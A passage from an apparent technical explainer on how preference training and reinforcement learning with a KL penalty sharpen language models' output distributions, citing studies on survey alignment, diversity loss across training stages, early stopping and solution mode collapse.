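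Plotting the change in the model's log-odds from the reference model against people's log-odds should give a straight line through zero with a slope of 1/β. Sampling noise in the annotators' votes flattens this line. If the true log-odds vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.4, the measured slope is about 6% too low with 400 annotators per prompt. With five, it falls to roughly a sixth of its true value, so a β of 0.1 looks like 0.6. A team with only a handful of labels per prompt could easily mistake this for a training failure.

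### Comparisons with survey answers

Santurkar and colleagues set the pattern for this research in 2023 by comparing language models' answers with those of Americans in a large opinion poll. They found that base models matched the public's distribution of answers more closely than post-trained models did. Those models are now obsolete, but the same result holds for recent ones.

Grief-Albert and colleagues used 59 economic questions from the Pew Research Center to compare three models before and after post-training. They sampled answers without a demographic prompt and with prompts to answer as a member of each of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants. The table shows the average share of a model's answers that would have to change to match the public's distribution of answers.

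| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3% | 45.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% |

Choosing among the options at random would score 27.1%, so all three post-trained models did much worse than chance, even though the researchers sampled from them at a temperature of 1.5 to make their answers more varied. The models also exaggerated the differences between groups by about a factor of two. Sharpening can produce that effect. If one group splits 60/40 and another 40/60, squaring each group's odds widens the difference between them from 20 points to 38.

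Liu and colleagues found the same concentration in larger models. People's answers to the World Values Survey had an average entropy of 0.766, while the models' probabilities for the same options averaged 0.17 to 0.51. The percentages the models stated were flatter than people's answers, averaging 0.83 to 0.87. This makes some similarity scores misleading. Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo-3.1-32B's stated percentages among 66 countries and regions, apparently because Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly.

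*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) corrected models' distributions afterwards, using regressions to convert the models' answer shares into people's. This raised similarity in about 95% of settings. But on the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 corrected scores for prompts without demographic details were exactly 80.3%, most likely because the regressions predicted much the same distribution whatever the models' answers were. One of the paper's methods also estimated each distribution from only five sampled answers, too few to measure log-odds.

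The largest comparison uses behaviour in psychology experiments instead of opinions. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled the choices of 208,021 participants and measured how much probability models gave to each choice. Post-trained models almost always predicted these choices less well than their base models did. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

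Binz and colleagues considered whether post-training only makes models more deterministic. If it did, a model's most likely answer would match people's choices as often as before, but it matched them less often. This rules out pure sharpening of the base model but is consistent with the odds formula, under which training can also change which response is most likely. For example, annotators may well reward a correct answer to a reasoning puzzle that most participants get wrong.

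All these studies fit the prediction that training makes outputs more one-sided, but none of them tests the formula. They don't report both preference splits and β for the same prompts. The formula also covers only the step from the reference model to the policy trained against it, while a comparison between a base model and a finished one measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and often reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

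### Diversity at each stage of training

Measurements at each training stage come closer to checking the formula. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF reduced the variety of outputs, both for a single prompt and across prompts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the comparison of training stages mentioned earlier, covered 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. It measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of a model's outputs, as a percentage of the base model's.

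| Version | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (long reasoning) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (direct answers) | 62% | 39% | 34% |

DPO narrowed the Think version's outputs only slightly, so when a team's final model is narrow, the cause may be another training stage rather than β. The two versions also used different preference data, so the reference model may not be the only reason DPO affected them differently. The study sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which narrows every model's outputs, so the percentages may differ at a temperature of 1.

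Preference training also makes different models more alike. Qiu and colleagues found that the average embedding distance between responses from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 fell from 0.252 after fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO, then to 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The formula predicts this if the preference data are similar. For example, if one reference model gives response A 30% of the time and another gives it 70%, training both on a 60/40 preference for A with β = 0.1 raises these rates to 96% and 99%. The gap in log-odds stays the same, but users will hardly notice it because both models now almost always give A.

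Variety in wording can survive or even grow while this happens. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open models from 2024 to 2026. Newer models repeated themselves more on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but differed more from one another on 14 of 21. The largest increases were in how responses begin and end. A diversity score that counts such differences could rise while a minority's view disappears.

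### Stopping early

Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that models are rarely trained to convergence, so they tend to stay close to their starting point even without a KL penalty. On a single prompt, stopping early looks the same as using a larger β. In the worked example, the policy moved 3.04 of the predicted 4.05, the same amount as it would have moved at the optimum for β = 0.133.

Comparing several prompts can distinguish a larger β from stopping early. A larger β shrinks every change by the same proportion, while stopping early leaves prompts with lopsided preferences furthest from their optimum. In DPO with plain gradient descent on separate pairs, each pair's margin moves at a rate proportional to p minus the win rate that the policy currently implies, and this difference closes more slowly when the target is extreme. By the time a 60/40 pair has covered 90% of the distance to its optimum,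 a 95/5 pair has covered only 63%. Testing several checkpoints is more direct, because a change that is still growing at the end of the run means that training stopped too soon.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared models post-trained with different settings, training lengths and dataset sizes. Models that fit the data more closely tended to produce less varied outputs, and adding examples reduced variety further. Larger models fit the data more closely, so the same recipe may bring them nearer to a one-sided optimum.

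Reinforcement learning on checkable problems shows a similar trade-off. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tested Tülu 3.1 on competition mathematics. After 2,400 training steps, the model solved more problems than its starting model when both had 16 attempts at each problem, but fewer when both had 256. An intermediate checkpoint also solved more than the fully trained model with 256 attempts.

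### When the network can't represent the optimum

If correct answers get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the ideal policy at a very small β gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that a network unable to represent this policy will instead collapse onto a few correct answers.

The paper illustrates the argument with a model small enough to calculate exactly. Each response has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible responses are correct, and the reference model gives a correct response about 35% of the time. The policy being trained chooses its last token based only on the second, so it can't directly match it to the first. It can still be right every time by repeating its first token.

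At β = 0.2, 97% of the trained policy's outputs were 000, 111 or 222. At β = 0.1, 97% were 000. Under the ideal policy, about half of the outputs would be the other six correct responses.

The paper attributes this collapse to the policy's limits. Those limits can explain why the policy lost the six responses, but not why it finally collapsed onto 000. A policy that divides its outputs among 000, 111 and 222 is also always correct, and it can stay closer to the reference. If the reference gave every response a probability of 1/27, at β = 0.1 an even division would score 1 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.78, while always giving 000 would score 1 − 0.1 × ln 27 = 0.67. Gradient ascent must therefore have missed the best policy that the limits allow. Another result in the paper supports this reading. A policy without these limits also collapsed at small β, and starting it from a solution found at a moderate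 β greatly reduced the problem.

The version of the limited policy that best covers the ideal policy's responses is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference. It is therefore reasonable for an objective that rewards correct answers to favour a different version, although the paper also objects that the limited policy could have stayed much closer to the ideal one.

This experiment involves no human preferences, and fitted rewards rarely tie exactly, but the same trade-off applies to preference training. If a network can't produce the ideal mixture of views, training will drop one whenever the gain in reward exceeds β times the extra divergence. A team can also use the starting-point test by training at a larger β first and then lowering it. If the final outputs differ from those of a run trained only at the lower β, that run had an optimisation problem.

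### When the response that starts ahead wins

Reinforcement learning can create the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues described, in which the more common of two equally good responses becomes even more common. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) studied this on problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph or planning a set of ingredients. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is, so no judge model has to decide whether two answers differ. The paper measures variety as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions.

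Training Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of problem reduced variety in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and problem type. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22.

They attribute this to the same feedback loop, in which training has fewer chances to reinforce a solution as it becomes rarer. With 16 samples per prompt, a solution with a 1% probability appears in about 15% of groups, and one with a 0.1% probability appears in under 2%. Storing one example of each solution and training on them all equally raised both accuracy and variety.

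In another of their tests, the results departed from the formula. Correct solutions all earned the same reward, so the variety among them shouldn't depend on β at the optimum. In runs with a small Qwen model, a larger β preserved more variety and lowered accuracy, so at least some of those runs can't have reached the optimum.

Commercial models' answers to these problems are also highly concentrated. GPT-5.6 Sol answered each of 128 graph-colouring problems eight times. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight included only 1.16 different colourings on average. Without measurements from before its training, nobody outside OpenAI can say which stage caused this.

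These results also come from checkable rewards, so they only partly apply to human preferences. Prompts that divide people evenly are the closest equivalent to problems with equally correct solutions. If reinforcement learning turns a reference model's 60/40 split between two responses into 95/5 on prompts where both people and the reward model are evenly divided, this feedback loop is a likely cause. Where people clearly prefer one response, the loop matters most when that response starts out rare, because training may not sample it often. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it doesn't have this loop unless a team keeps collecting new responses from the model as it trains.
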